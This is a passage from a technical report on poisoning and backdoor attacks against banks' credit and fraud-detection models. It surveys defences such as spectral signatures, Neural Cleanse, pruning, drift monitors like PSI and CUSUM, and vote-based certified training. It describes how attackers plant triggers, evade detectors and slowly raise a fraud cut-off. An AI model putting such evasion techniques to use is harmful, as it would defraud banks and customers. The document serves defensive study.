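A targeted attack is much harder to find with random checks. In the score-band example, an attacker changed 7 labels in a table of 50,000 loans, and auditors would have to check about 17,400 loans for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the attack only works if it moves a group across the cut-off, so they could concentrate on groups just on the approval side. The band in this example contains 177 loans marked as repaid, and checking 60 of those would give the same chance.

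### Trial training on a trusted sample

A bank can also test a new batch of data by training the model once with the batch and once without it, then comparing the two versions on a sample whose labels staff have verified by hand. If the batch raises the error rate by more than chance would explain, the bank rejects it. Researchers call this method "reject on negative impact".

This test assumes that poisoned data noticeably worsens the model's performance on the trusted sample, but targeted poison may not. The 100 invented loans raised the accuracy of the bank's model by about 0.28 percentage points, so the test would have accepted them. Paladini and colleagues add that during a slow attack on a fraud detector, the bank might have to collect fraudulent transfers for a long time before the detector's performance fell noticeably, and it would lose money in the meantime.

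In a related check, the bank compares answers instead of errors, running the current model and its proposed replacement on the same held-out cases and investigating if many answers differ. Ermilova and colleagues designed backdoors to pass this check in models that read payment histories. The networks they edited to respond to two rare merchant codes passed in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, and their accuracy on clean held-out customers did not change. The check can reveal a trigger only if some of the held-out cases contain it.

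### Traces inside a neural network

A network that has learned a trigger must represent it somewhere, so poisoned rows may have something in common inside the network even if their columns look ordinary. Spectral signatures is a method that looks for this common trace. It takes the trained network and its training rows, usually one label at a time, and records the outputs of the neurons in a late layer (the activations) for each row. In TabNet, this gives a list of 64 numbers per row. If hᵢ is the list for row i, h̄ is the average list and v is the direction in which the lists vary most, the row's score is

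sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².

A separate group of high scores suggests poisoning. An automated version deletes the highest-scoring rows, up to 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned rows, so the bank has to guess that number. The method also requires the training rows, which a dishonest supplier would not hand over.

Pleiter and colleagues found spectral signatures the most effective of the three defences they tried. In TabNet, the method separated poisoned rows from clean ones for most of their triggers. It failed on the particle-physics table with the common-value trigger, which works there even without poisoning. They then simulated an attacker who knows about the defence and builds the trigger from values common among rows with the desired label. This attacker defeated the defence in most cases. On the forest table the poisoned rows still stood out, but a harmless group with a different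 label produced a similar pattern, so a defender could easily have raised a false alarm.

Tajalli and colleagues gave the method an advantage by supplying the true poisoning rate of 2%. It deleted the top-ranked 3% of rows and still failed in more than three quarters of cases, although it mostly worked on the small bank-marketing table. Even with a perfect ranking, deleting 3% of the census table would have removed about 260 clean rows along with the 520 poisoned ones.

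Activation clustering uses the same kind of activations to divide the rows under each label into two groups of similar rows. It flags a group that is small and clearly separate from the rest, and someone then inspects the rows in that group. The method assumes that untampered rows with the same label produce similar activations. But borrowers who repaid may include students and pensioners, who have little else in common and could form two groups without any tampering. Neither Pleiter's group nor Tajalli's tested activation clustering on their backdoors.

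Høyheim and colleagues, who work mainly at Norway's defence research institute, developed a version for tabular data that also identifies the suspicious column. It applies to networks whose neurons output either zero or a plain weighted sum. For any single row, such a network reduces to a linear formula, so the contribution of column j to the answer for row i is

φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the value in that column and βᵢⱼ is its slope in the formula. The method groups rows with similar contributions, then compares each group's averages with those of the largest group. Columns with a large gap are suspects, and an analyst checks whether the same value keeps recurring in them.

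The researchers tested the method on a network that detects attacks in computer traffic from 121 columns of data. They planted a trigger in 1% of the rows by setting one column to 66 instead of its usual 62 to 64. Among the rows that the network classified as harmless, the method found a separate group of 3,233, all with the value 66. Only three other rows had that value. The researchers then removed the connections that the trigger used between this column and the rest of the network. Without any retraining, the network then detected 91% of attacks carrying the trigger, up from 5% and about the same as for other attacks. With a trigger in two columns, 12% of the triggered rows were in the main group, but the repair still raised detection from 0% to 90%.

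These results are promising but preliminary. They come from one simulated dataset, the same researchers planted and removed the backdoors, and a range check would have found the value 66. The method needs data that contains the trigger, but not a trusted clean sample. It also cannot tell a backdoor from a strong legitimate pattern, so the analyst has to know the business well enough to distinguish them.

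### Feature-attribution reviews

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among the input columns, as φ does above. Other attribution methods work for tree models. Reviewers usually look at each column's average influence over many decisions. They become suspicious if the model relies heavily on a column with no sensible connection to default or fraud.

Averages can hide a backdoor almost completely. In the £7,310 example, the trigger lowers an applicant's predicted risk from 40% to 1%, but only 100 of the 50,100 training rows contain it, so its average influence over the whole table is 0.08 percentage points. Pleiter and colleagues found that poisoning left the ranking of columns by importance mostly unchanged.

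Plotting the loan amount's contribution for each row would reveal more, because 100 points at £7,310 would lie far from their neighbours. A trigger that combines common values in several columns would be harder to see, because no single column has to account for the whole effect. *Crushing the Evidence* (2026) warns that attackers can also make a model's explanations misleading.

### Searching for the trigger

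A bank that has only the finished model can try to reconstruct a trigger. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, takes the model and some clean inputs. For each possible answer, it computes the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for nearly every input. If one answer needs an unusually small change, that change may be a trigger. The usual score is

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

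where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A score above 2 raises an alarm.

The comparison needs several possible answers, but a loan model has only two. Suppose the smallest change is 3 units for a refusal and 1 unit for an approval. The median is 2, both sizes are 1 unit from it, and both scores are 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. Any other pair of different sizes gives the same score, so the comparison can never trigger an alarm.

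Tajalli and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse missed all their backdoors, and they take this as evidence that CatBack is hard to detect. However, on the four tables with two possible answers, 11 of the 12 backdoored networks scored about 0.67, and the clean ones scored almost the same, as the formula predicts. Another test, Beatrix, compares how a network's internal features vary together and flags the network when the logarithm of its score exceeds 2. It gave −0.39 for 11 of the same 12 networks, which is roughly the logarithm of 0.67, so Beatrix probably had the same problem.

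The forest table was a fairer test because it has seven possible answers, and both methods missed CatBack there too. One clean network had a higher Neural Cleanse score (1.91) than any of the backdoored ones (at most 1.52). *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that Neural Cleanse works well on triggers confined to a small patch of an image but can miss those spread across the whole input. Some newer methods therefore search the network's internal features as well.

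Pleiter and colleagues tried a simpler search that needs only the model's answers. They set one column at a time to each of its possible values and recorded how often the model gave each answer. This revealed a trigger in a minor column of the forest table, the slope of the ground. When they put the trigger in elevation, one of the most important columns, the search also produced a false lead, because values near 500 made the model give a different answer every time. Clean models can react just as strongly to an important column, as the loan model did to the credit sub-grade.

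The search also takes much longer when a trigger spans several columns. In a table with 60 columns and 100 possible values in each, testing every single value takes 6,000 trials, while testing every combination of values in three columns takes about 34 billion.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

A bank can try to remove a backdoor without first checking whether one exists. Fine-pruning measures how active each of the network's neurons is on a set of trusted clean rows, removes the least active ones, and then continues training on those rows to restore accuracy. It assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that are barely active on ordinary cases.

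Pleiter and colleagues tested pruning, followed by further training on clean rows, on the forest table with FT-Transformer. They had to remove half of the neurons in the affected layers to eliminate the backdoor. Accuracy began to fall well before the attack weakened, which suggests that the backdoor shared neurons with ordinary cases. Pruning lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.7%, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2%. After further training, accuracy recovered to 92.1%, with an attack success rate of 4.2%. Overall, the error rate rose from 4.6% to 7.9%, which the researchers call a small loss.

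The results against CatBack were much less consistent. Tajalli and colleagues removed up to 90% of the neurons in the chosen layers and then trained the networks further. The table shows percentages before and after this treatment.

| Data | FT-Transformer, attack success | FT-Transformer, accuracy | SAINT, attack success | SAINT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 99.6 → 25.4 | 86.4 → 85.3 | 93.4 → 84.3 | 85.7 → 87.9 |
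| Bank marketing | 99.9 → 23.3 | 86.4 → 80.9 | 100 → 99.96 | 85.9 → 86.9 |
| Card payments | 99.98 → 0.15 | 99.95 → 99.95 | 99.9 → 91.5 | 99.94 → 99.95 |
| Forest | 100 → 98.7 | 96.3 → 79.3 | 99.97 → 65.5 | 96.7 → 90.6 |
| Particle physics | 100 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 77.2 | 99.95 → 77.7 | 80.6 → 78.9 |

The treatment brought the attack success rate below 30% in only three of the ten cases, all with FT-Transformer. A bank could not tell whether the treatment had worked, because it wouldn't know the trigger and could measure only accuracy. SAINT's accuracy on the bank-marketing data rose slightly, while the backdoor still worked almost every time. A malicious supplier can also build a network that resists additional training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test.

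### What works for tree models

Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees. These have no neurons, so spectral signatures, activation clustering, Beatrix and fine-pruning cannot be applied to them. Neural Cleanse follows the slope of the model's output to find a small change to the input, but a tree's output moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Pleiter's and Tajalli's groups both planted backdoors in XGBoost, but they tested the model-level defences only on neural networks. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a bank could find a backdoor in a tree model.

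All the data checks still apply, because they do not depend on the type of model. Attribution reviews and the search through possible values also still apply. A bank could also train a neural network on the same table only to find suspicious rows, then delete those rows before fitting the trees. CatBack's poisoned rows affected both kinds of model, so the network would probably learn the trigger too, but spectral signatures might still fail to detect it.

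An advantage of trees is that a program can list every end point and the conditions that lead to it. An end point for loans between £7,309 and £7,311, where every borrower repaid, would deserve a closer look. Neither group reports trying this. The results would probably be less clear in practice, because a boosted model can spread a trigger over hundreds of trees, and small groups of honest borrowers can also produce narrow end points.

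## Detecting slow change in a model that is in service

A bank that retrains its fraud detector every week can compare each new version with the last and hold back any version that differs too much. The fraudster who raises the detector's cut-off by 5% a week passes this check every time, because each comparison uses a version he has already influenced.

A tighter limit would only slow him down. If the bank held back any version that differed from the previous one by more than 4%, he could raise the cut-off by 3% a week and still double it in 24 weeks. Honest changes would also often exceed a very tight limit. To detect slow change, the bank has to compare the current version with a much older one, or add up the small changes.

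### Score bands that shift a little each month

Lenders already look for slow change among their applicants. Defaults take a year or so to appear, so in the meantime lenders check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose loans they used to build the model. The most widely used measure, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is the population stability index (PSI):

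PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q).

The sum runs over bands, such as ranges of the credit score. For each band, q is the share of people in the baseline sample who fall in it, and p is the share now. The index is 0 if nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

In this example, a lender's applicants start out evenly split across four score bands, from the riskiest (band 1) to the safest (band 4). Each month, band 1's share of applicants falls by 3 percentage points and band 2's by 1, while band 3's rises by 1 and band 4's by 3.

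| Month | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | PSI against the previous month | PSI against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – | – |
| 1 | 22% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 19% | 23% | 27% | 31% | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 16% | 22% | 28% | 34% | 0.009 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 13% | 21% | 29% | 37% | 0.010 | 0.138 |

In the first month, band 1 contributes (0.22 − 0.25) × ln(0.22/0.25) = 0.0038, and the four bands together give 0.0080. Every monthly step scores below 0.01 (the last is 0.0096 before rounding), far under the warning level, but the whole shift scores 0.138, which is above it. A lender that compares each month only with the previous one sees nothing unusual, although the share of applicants in the riskiest band has almost halved.

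The monthly scores add up to only 0.035, so summing them would not solve the problem. For small changes, the index is close to Σ (p − q)²/q, so it grows with the square of the change. If someone splits a shift into four equal steps, each step scores about a sixteenth of what the whole shift would score at once. With 24 steps, each would score less than 0.0003.

The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If nothing has changed and 1,000 people apply in a month, chance alone pushes the four-band index above 0.0078 about one month in twenty. With 10,000 applicants, the level exceeded that often falls to 0.0008, so even the first monthly step in the table would stand out clearly. A lender could therefore replace the fixed warning level with a statistical test, but large samples make such tests too sensitive. Du Pisanie and co-authors give the example of a customer base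 that changes from 50% to 50.5% male. In samples of 100,000, a standard test puts the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance at only 0.15%, yet few lenders would want an alarm about it.

Du Pisanie and colleagues instead propose a measure that weighs each band's change by the band's size, is proportional to the change rather than to its square, and does not depend on the number of applicants. The shift in the table scores 0.185, well above their suggested level of 0.1, but each monthly step scores only 0.046, so the choice of baseline still matters more than the formula.

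Chance can also hide a large shift. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) reports results for a deliberately shifted variable in simulated loan data. The variable's index averaged above 0.25 but was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated samples.

More seriously, the index barely reacts to a change confined to a few customers. The 100 invented loans in the earlier poisoning example raised one score band from 0.4% to 0.6% of the training table, which gives an index of 0.0008. Another measure in the 2023 review takes the largest relative change in any band, here about 50%. That would expose the invented loans, but small bands also vary a lot by chance. If 40 of a month's 10,000 applicants normally fall into a band, the number will reach 50 or more by chance about once a year.

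### Adding up small changes

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up changes that are too small to raise an alarm alone. After each retraining it updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the latest change, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at 0 and never goes below 0, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit h. If a rise is followed by a similar fall, the total drops back to 0, but a steady rise of more than k a week keeps increasing the total.

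For the fraud detector, the bank can use the change in the logarithm of the cut-off, with an allowance of 0.02 and a limit of 0.1. Logarithms turn compounding percentage rises into amounts that can be added. A weekly rise of 5% gives ln 1.05 = 0.0488, which exceeds the allowance by 0.0288. These excesses add up to 0.086 after three weeks and 0.115 after four, so the alarm sounds in week 4.

A frozen baseline detects the same fraudster one week later than the CUSUM. If the alarm is set to sound when the cut-off is more than 25% above its original €1,000, it sounds in week 5, when the cut-off rises from €1,216 to €1,276. If the bank responds immediately to the CUSUM, the fraudster has made four payments totalling about €4,310, compared with €51,100 over 26 weeks without an effective monitor.

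Adaptive-window tests divide a stretch of recent values into an older and a newer part, and report drift when the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold. In the 5% example, the average cut-off over four weeks is 22% higher than over the previous four, which is a much clearer signal than the 5% difference between two consecutive weeks. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a well-known version called ADWIN, which lengthens its window while the data is stable. The paper also describes the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM that accumulates differences between a model's current accuracy and its average accuracy over an earlier period.

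Adaptive windows suit a system that has to follow its customers' habits, but they are a poor defence against a patient attacker. When ADWIN detects drift, it discards the older part of the window. It then compares new values with the remaining ones, which the attacker may have influenced. A bank that uses such a test still needs a fixed baseline that alarms don't reset automatically.

### Honest drift sets off the same alarms

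Prices rise, and customers get used to making larger payments online. Suppose these legitimate changes raise the cut-off by 1% a week, while a more careful fraudster at another bank raises it by 1.5%. The table shows when each alarm would sound.

| Weekly rise in the cut-off | More than 10% above last week | CUSUM above 0.1 | More than 25% above the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (fraudster) | never | week 4 | week 5 |
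| 1.5% (fraudster) | never | never | week 15 |
| 1% (honest drift) | never | never | week 23 |

The careful fraudster never triggers the CUSUM because his weekly increase, ln 1.015 = 0.0149, is less than the allowance. With these settings, a fraudster could raise the cut-off by 2% a week indefinitely, nearly tripling it in a year. Comparison with the baseline would detect this, but eight weeks after flagging the 1.5% fraudster, it also flags honest customers.

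Better settings help only a little. With an allowance of 0.012, the CUSUM would raise no alarm on the honest drift and would detect the careful fraudster in week 35. But to choose that allowance, the bank would have to know in advance how fast honest payments grow, and the fraudster could slow down to the same pace. The two series of cut-offs would then be identical, so no test of the cut-off alone could tell them apart.

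When staff investigate a baseline alarm and decide that the drift is legitimate, they usually set a new baseline so that the alarm stops. If they are wrong, the fraudster can raise the cut-off by another 25%. After five such mistakes, the cut-off could be almost four times its original level.

Some honest shifts don't reflect a change in risk. Du Pisanie and co-authors describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for an advertising campaign, each person's file gains an enquiry, and many people look riskier than they are. Shifts can also cancel out, so that the average prediction stays the same even though one feature moves applicants towards lower predicted risk and another moves them towards higher risk. The stability measures can't distinguish any of these causes, and the researchers leave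 that to the lender to investigate.

### Drift detectors under attack

Computer scientists have tested what happens when an attacker poisons the data that a drift detector monitors. None of the experiments used bank data, but several of the problems they found would probably also occur in a bank.

Many systems respond to drift automatically. They start storing recent rows at the first warning and, when the detector confirms the drift, replace the current model with one trained on those rows. An attacker who causes a false alarm can make the system train on data the attacker supplied. Korycki and Krawczyk add that false data during a real change can slow the model's adaptation and wastes the time of the people who label cases by hand.

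One study tested two kinds of poisoning. In the first, the attacker plants separate false rows. In the second, he plants groups of rows that consistently follow an invented pattern, so they look like a real change in the data. The tests used twelve data streams of between one million and 9.6 million rows, including sensor readings, computer traffic and physics data. A decision tree learned continuously from each stream, and one of five standard drift detectors determined when it should adapt.

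When the researchers changed the labels of 5% or 10% of the rows at random, the trees still performed acceptably. At higher rates, up to 25%, their accuracy often fell close to random guessing. The invented patterns did more damage. The researchers added between 10 and 100 groups of 250 rows, at most 2.5% of a stream, and with enough groups the trees did worse than random guessing with each of the five detectors. The effect is surprisingly large for so few rows, and it would be more convincing if others had repeated it.

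Korycki and Krawczyk also built a detector to distinguish hostile drift from genuine drift. It is a small neural network that learns to reproduce recent rows and their labels, and it reports a drift when the trend in its errors changes. Two additions protect it from poisoned data. One limits the influence of rows far from the rest, and the other ignores input values that look corrupted. The first helped more against individual false rows, and the second helped more against invented patterns. With both, accuracy declined only gradually in the tests with individual false rows.

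Korycki and Krawczyk's detector depends on the assumption that honest drift becomes more and more common in the data, whereas an attack comes in bursts and affects a small share of the rows. A patient fraudster would violate this assumption, because slow manipulation also affects few rows but grows steadily, as honest drift does. The experiments used sudden or random poisoning and did not include an attacker who imitates gradual change.

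Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) later examined how well drift alarms coincide with poisoned data. In *Online AutoML*, they poisoned five continuously learning models that detect attacks on networks of internet-connected devices. Their most sensitive drift detector, which monitors the distance between a model's errors, raised 24 alarms in one run with 40% of the training data poisoned, but only one coincided with a poisoned row. When the poison consisted of changed labels, none did. Another model raised 13 alarms whether the researchers had added random noise to none, 40% or all of its training rows.

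Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that a drift alarm is not proof of poisoning. The 13 alarms raised without any poisoning support this, but the test was weak because that model scored the same as a program that always gives the most common answer. The single match between the 24 alarms and the poisoned rows is harder to interpret. With 40% of the rows poisoned, chance alone should have produced about ten matches, so the result may depend on how the researchers matched alarms to rows. The damage may also appear some time after the model learns from poisoned data. The researchers used one dataset and did not repeat their runs.

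### Strong attacks can make themselves visible

A drift detector can still protect a model if its alarms send the right cases to a person. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this on malicious software in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A neural network classifies each file as malicious or harmless. A separate detector ranks the files by how much they differ from the training data, and an analyst examines the 500 most unusual. The test sets held about 4,100 and 6,200 files. An attacker must get a malicious file classified as harmless and also keep it out of the top 500.

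Changes that help a malicious file fool a classifier can also make the file easier to detect. In one dataset, larger changes raised the attack's success against the classifier alone from about 78% to between 96% and 100%. When the classifier was combined with a detector called CADE, success began to fall once the changes became large. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each class, and heavily altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data.

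Poisoning produced a similar result. The researchers added correctly labelled harmless files containing a trigger to the training data. Adding more of these files did not weaken the attack on the classifier alone, but it could make the attack less successful against the classifier and detector together. The neural network inside the detector had to learn to tell the poisoned files apart, and it moved files with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless class, which made them look more unusual.

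Transcendent, the other detector in the study, lacked this advantage because it judges a file by its distance from a decision boundary. A file far on the harmless side counts as typical even if it resembles no other harmless file, so large changes worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. Yang and colleagues conclude that attackers have to adapt their method to each detector.

A lender could conclude from this that poisoned cases may become conspicuous if an attacker poisons too much data at once. But the models in the experiment were poisoned in a single retraining, and an attacker who makes small changes over many rounds avoids the conditions that made CADE effective. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on keeping malware detectors up to date, calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge.

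### A second model that outsiders cannot study

Hostile drift, unlike honest drift, depends on the model in use. A fraudster adjusts his payments to whatever the bank's detector accepts, while customers who gradually make larger payments do so regardless of which detector the bank runs. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes a detection method based on this difference.

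A firm can rank the features by how well they predict the answer and assign them alternately to two models, so that each gets a fair share of the useful ones. The first model makes all the decisions. The second scores the same cases, but only the firm sees its scores. An attacker can test inputs on the first model until some pass, but these tests reveal nothing about how the hidden model uses its features. Inputs that pass the first model this way are therefore likely to still score as suspicious on the second.

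The system uses the training data to estimate how often the two models normally disagree. If disagreement rises well above that level, people label a sample of recent cases. The system retrains the models only if these labels confirm that performance has dropped. Sethi and Kantardzic report that this method detected simulated attacks that older methods missed and needed labels for fewer than 6% of cases on average.

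A payment-fraud detector could decide using amounts and countries, while a hidden model checks payment times and device details. The fraudster in the 5% example might then raise his amounts without knowing that he always pays at an unusual hour. But the bank would lose some accuracy, because the deciding model could no longer use every feature. The method also works poorly against someone who imitates all of a customer's habits, as the attacker in the Milan experiment tried to do from the victim's own device.

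The experiments covered attackers who disguise their inputs, not those who poison training data. If the bank labels the fraudster's accepted payments as legitimate and retrains both models on them, the hidden model gradually learns to accept them too, and the two models disagree less. Keeping a frozen copy of the hidden model would avoid this. Natural drift can also increase disagreement if it affects features that only one model uses. Labelled cases then show whether the model has become less accurate, but not whether someone intended it.

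### Separating changes in the model from changes in the customers

A bank that keeps an old version of its model can find out how much of a shift in its approval rate comes from the model. Suppose the bank approved 60% of applicants in January and 66% of 10,000 applicants in June. It runs the June applications through the January model, which approves 62%. The applicants therefore account for 2 percentage points of the rise, and changes in the model account for the other 4 points, or 400 approvals.

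The lender can then break down those 400 by customer group. One broker may have sent 500 of the June applicants. If the January model approves 200 of them and the June model approves 450, this broker's clients make up 5% of the applicants but 250 of the 400 additional approvals. Both models scored the same people, so a change in the broker's clientele cannot explain the difference. The increase may still be legitimate, because the model may have correctly learned that the broker's recent clients repaid unusually well.

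A bank that compares 200 small groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will flag about ten even if nobody has tampered with the model. It can reduce that number by setting a stricter limit or by investigating only groups that stand out in several successive versions. Comparing each version only with the previous one would again miss a slow change, so the bank should also compare the groups' results with those of the frozen baseline.

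*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* gives evidence from image classifiers that an older model makes a better baseline. The paper measures how much the current network's answers on new training images differ from those of an older copy. For one type of network, the average difference from a copy saved 4 passes through the training data earlier was 0.43 for clean images and 0.73 for poisoned ones. With a copy 28 passes old, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02. For another type, the answers differed less on poisoned images than on clean ones at 4 passes, and a clear gap appeared only at 28.

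The difference for clean images also grew with the age of the copy. For the first network, it reached 2.46 at 36 passes, higher than the difference for poisoned images at 4 passes. A fixed alarm level, like the 25% limit on the cut-off, would therefore produce more false alarms as the copy aged.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows about this comparison and tries to keep the difference small. In their strictest test, the final step of the attack then lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points, instead of 30. But this attacker computes each poisoned image to exploit the current network, which is partly why an older one responds differently. Real payments from a taken-over account may not produce such a clear difference between the old and current models.

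### Evidence about the cause

Confirmed outcomes are the most direct evidence that a shift is harmful. In payment fraud, the bank can seek confirmation without waiting for complaints. It can phone the account holders about payments that the current detector accepts but the frozen baseline would flag. If customers confirm that they made these payments, the drift is probably legitimate. If several have never heard of the payee, the bank has found the fraud and can correct the labels before the next retraining. The calls are much less useful when the account holder is working with the fraudster.

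For loans, outcomes come later and can be hard to interpret. In the earlier score-band example, the invented loans lowered the recorded default rate from 15% to 10%. If the bank then approves 100 people in the band, it expects about 10 defaults, with a standard deviation of 3. At the true rate of 15%, it would see about 15, a difference that could still be bad luck. With 200 approvals, the bank expects 20 defaults and sees about 30, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. That is a reason to investigate, but by then the loans have been outstanding for about a year.

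A bank can check a model on the day of each retraining by running the new version on a fixed set of cases whose correct answers it has verified, such as old frauds and borrowers who defaulted. One case might be a fraudulent transfer of €1,200, which the original detector flags. If the cut-off rises by 5% a week, the detector starts to accept this transfer after the fourth retraining. At 1.5% a week this happens after the thirteenth, and at 1%, the rate without manipulation, after the nineteenth.

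A fixed set of test cases also reacts to honest drift, but it shows whether the detector has become worse at handling known cases, such as by newly accepting a known fraud. This is more useful than measuring the size of the change. The bank should include cases on both sides of the decision boundary and from many customer groups, and keep them secret so that an attacker cannot avoid them. Like other tests on held-out cases, the set can miss a backdoor. It also becomes less representative as customers and fraudsters change their habits, so the bank has to add new cases while keeping the old ones.

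To look for intent, the bank has to trace the shift to the data that caused it. It can retrain the model without the rows from one customer, broker or supplier and see whether the shift disappears. In the 5% example, one payment a week from a single customer causes the entire rise, so the cut-off falls back to €1,000 when that customer's payments are removed. If no one were manipulating the model, the rise would come from many customers making larger payments, and removing any one of them would barely change the cut-off.

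This method requires much more computation when there are many sources, since testing 50 suppliers separately means training the model 50 more times. It can also miss a fraudster who spreads his payments over 30 accounts, because the other 29 still influence the model when the bank removes one. The bank would have to remove whole groups of accounts that share a payee, device or network address. A shift traced to one source may still be innocent, for instance if a supplier has changed how it records income, but investigators will know whose records to examine.

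Unusually strong correlation between models is another clue, as it was at Two Sigma. With a hidden second model, the clue is unusually weak correlation, because the attacker's inputs make the two models agree less. A bank can record the normal correlation between the scores of separately built models, overall and for each customer group, and investigate a lasting change in either direction. If all the models learn from the same payment records, though, the fraudster's payments can shift them together and leave the correlation unchanged.

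## Limiting the damage: robust training, internal controls and law

A fraudster may escape detection by raising a detector's cut-off no faster than honest customers would. A bank can still limit the effect of undetected manipulation by training the model so that a few false rows, or a few months of them, cannot change a decision, and by restricting who can alter the data, the training process and the stored model.

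### A vote among models trained on separate data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed dividing the training table into slices, training a separate model on each, and letting the models vote. A false row is in only one slice, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose a bank uses nine slices, and seven of the models refuse an applicant while two approve. Two invented loans can change at most two votes. That leaves five against four, and the bank still refuses the applicant. A third invented loan could tip the vote. In general, the number of added or deleted rows that a decision withstands is

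(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing row counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one row and adding another, possibly in a different slice. The seven-to-two vote therefore withstands only one altered row.

The bank can compute this number from the votes it sees, even if someone has already poisoned the table. If the vote is seven to two, removing any two rows, including two false ones, would not change the decision.

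Each row's slice must depend only on that row's contents, so that an attacker cannot move other rows between slices by adding new ones. The trees in an ordinary random forest also vote, but the forest offers no such guarantee. It usually draws each tree's rows at random from the whole table, so one false row can enter many trees.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. It could also protect the tabular foundation models that take past loans as context. The bank would divide the context into nine parts and query the model once with each. A false copy of the applicant would then affect only one answer, and the model would need no extra training.

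### What the vote costs

Using more slices lets the vote withstand more false rows, but each model then learns from less data. The winning answer needs a lead of about 200 votes to withstand the 100 false loans that planted the £7,310 trigger. With just over 200 slices, each model would learn from fewer than 250 loans, of which about 12 defaulted.

Splitting the training data works least well for small groups. The score band in the earlier example held 200 loans with 30 defaults. Ten slices would each hold about 20 of these loans, and the default rate would be 12% or more in only about 60% of the slices. With one model trained on each slice, a typical vote would be six to four for refusal, which would withstand at most one false row. In some splits, the vote would be wrong even with clean data.

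Levine and Feizi's results on images also depend heavily on how much data a model needs. With handwritten digits, adding or deleting more than 500 training images did not change the model's answer for at least half of the test images. With small colour photographs, which are much harder to classify, the number was nine.

They got better results by assuming that the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from every record in the table, but only from the labels in its own slice. Predictions for at least half of the digit images withstood more than 600 changed labels, 1% of the total, and accuracy stayed above 93%. For the photographs, the number rose to over 300. This version would suit a lender that trusts its application records but not the people who mark loans as repaid.

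*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid this drawback. The conjecture is that if a case takes n clean rows to learn, the number of false rows a table of N rows can withstand is at most proportional to N/n. Voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when each slice uses the most data-efficient learning method. A table of 50,000 loans could then withstand roughly 100 false rows for a pattern that takes 500 rows to learn, but only about five for one that takes 10,000.

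*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a refinement that uses each row more than once. For example, it could divide the table into ten parts and copy each part into two of ten training sets. Each model then learns from about a fifth of the data, as it would with five slices, but ten models vote. This improves the guarantee but requires training more models.

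### Guarantees stated in time

A guarantee against a limited number of poisoned rows is of little use if an attacker can add as many as he likes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure an attack by its timing instead. Its earliness is the time from the first poisoned row to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from the first poisoned row to the last. Both counts include the first and last periods. If someone plants false rows from March through May and the bank collects data through August, the attack has an earliness of six months and a duration of three.

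Their defence also uses a vote. In each period, the bank trains one new model on the data from the last n periods, and the latest k models vote on every case. Suppose n is two months and k is 11, and all 11 models would refuse an applicant. An attack that began in the last five months can have reached only the five newest models, so the bank still refuses by six votes to five. An attack of four months at any time in the past can have reached only

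4 + n − 1 = 5

models, because the last poisoned month also enters the next model's training data. The applicant is refused in both cases, even if the attacker added a million rows.

The proof assumes that an attacker cannot choose the dates on the rows. A bank can prevent customers and suppliers from doing so by recording when each row arrives, but someone with write access to the database could still backdate rows. The bank should also treat a relabelled row as new, because otherwise an attacker could put a false label on an old record without changing its date.

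Voting over time would slow the fraudster who raises a detector's cut-off by 5% a week. Suppose the 11 latest weekly versions vote on each payment. Each new version allows 5% more than the largest payment accepted in the past week, but the fraudster has to wait until six versions allow the higher amount, so the limit rises by 5% only every six weeks. After 26 weeks the limit is about €1,216, compared with €3,556 without voting, and the fraudster has taken about €28,300 instead of €51,100.

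The same delay affects honest customers. The limit can rise by only about 0.8% a week on average, so if honest payments grow by 1% a week, the largest of them will eventually exceed it. The bank also needs six new versions before most of its voters have been trained on a new kind of fraud. Wang and Feizi tested their method on nearly 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. A slow reaction does less harm in sorting headlines than in screening payments.

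### Limits on one source, and a waiting period

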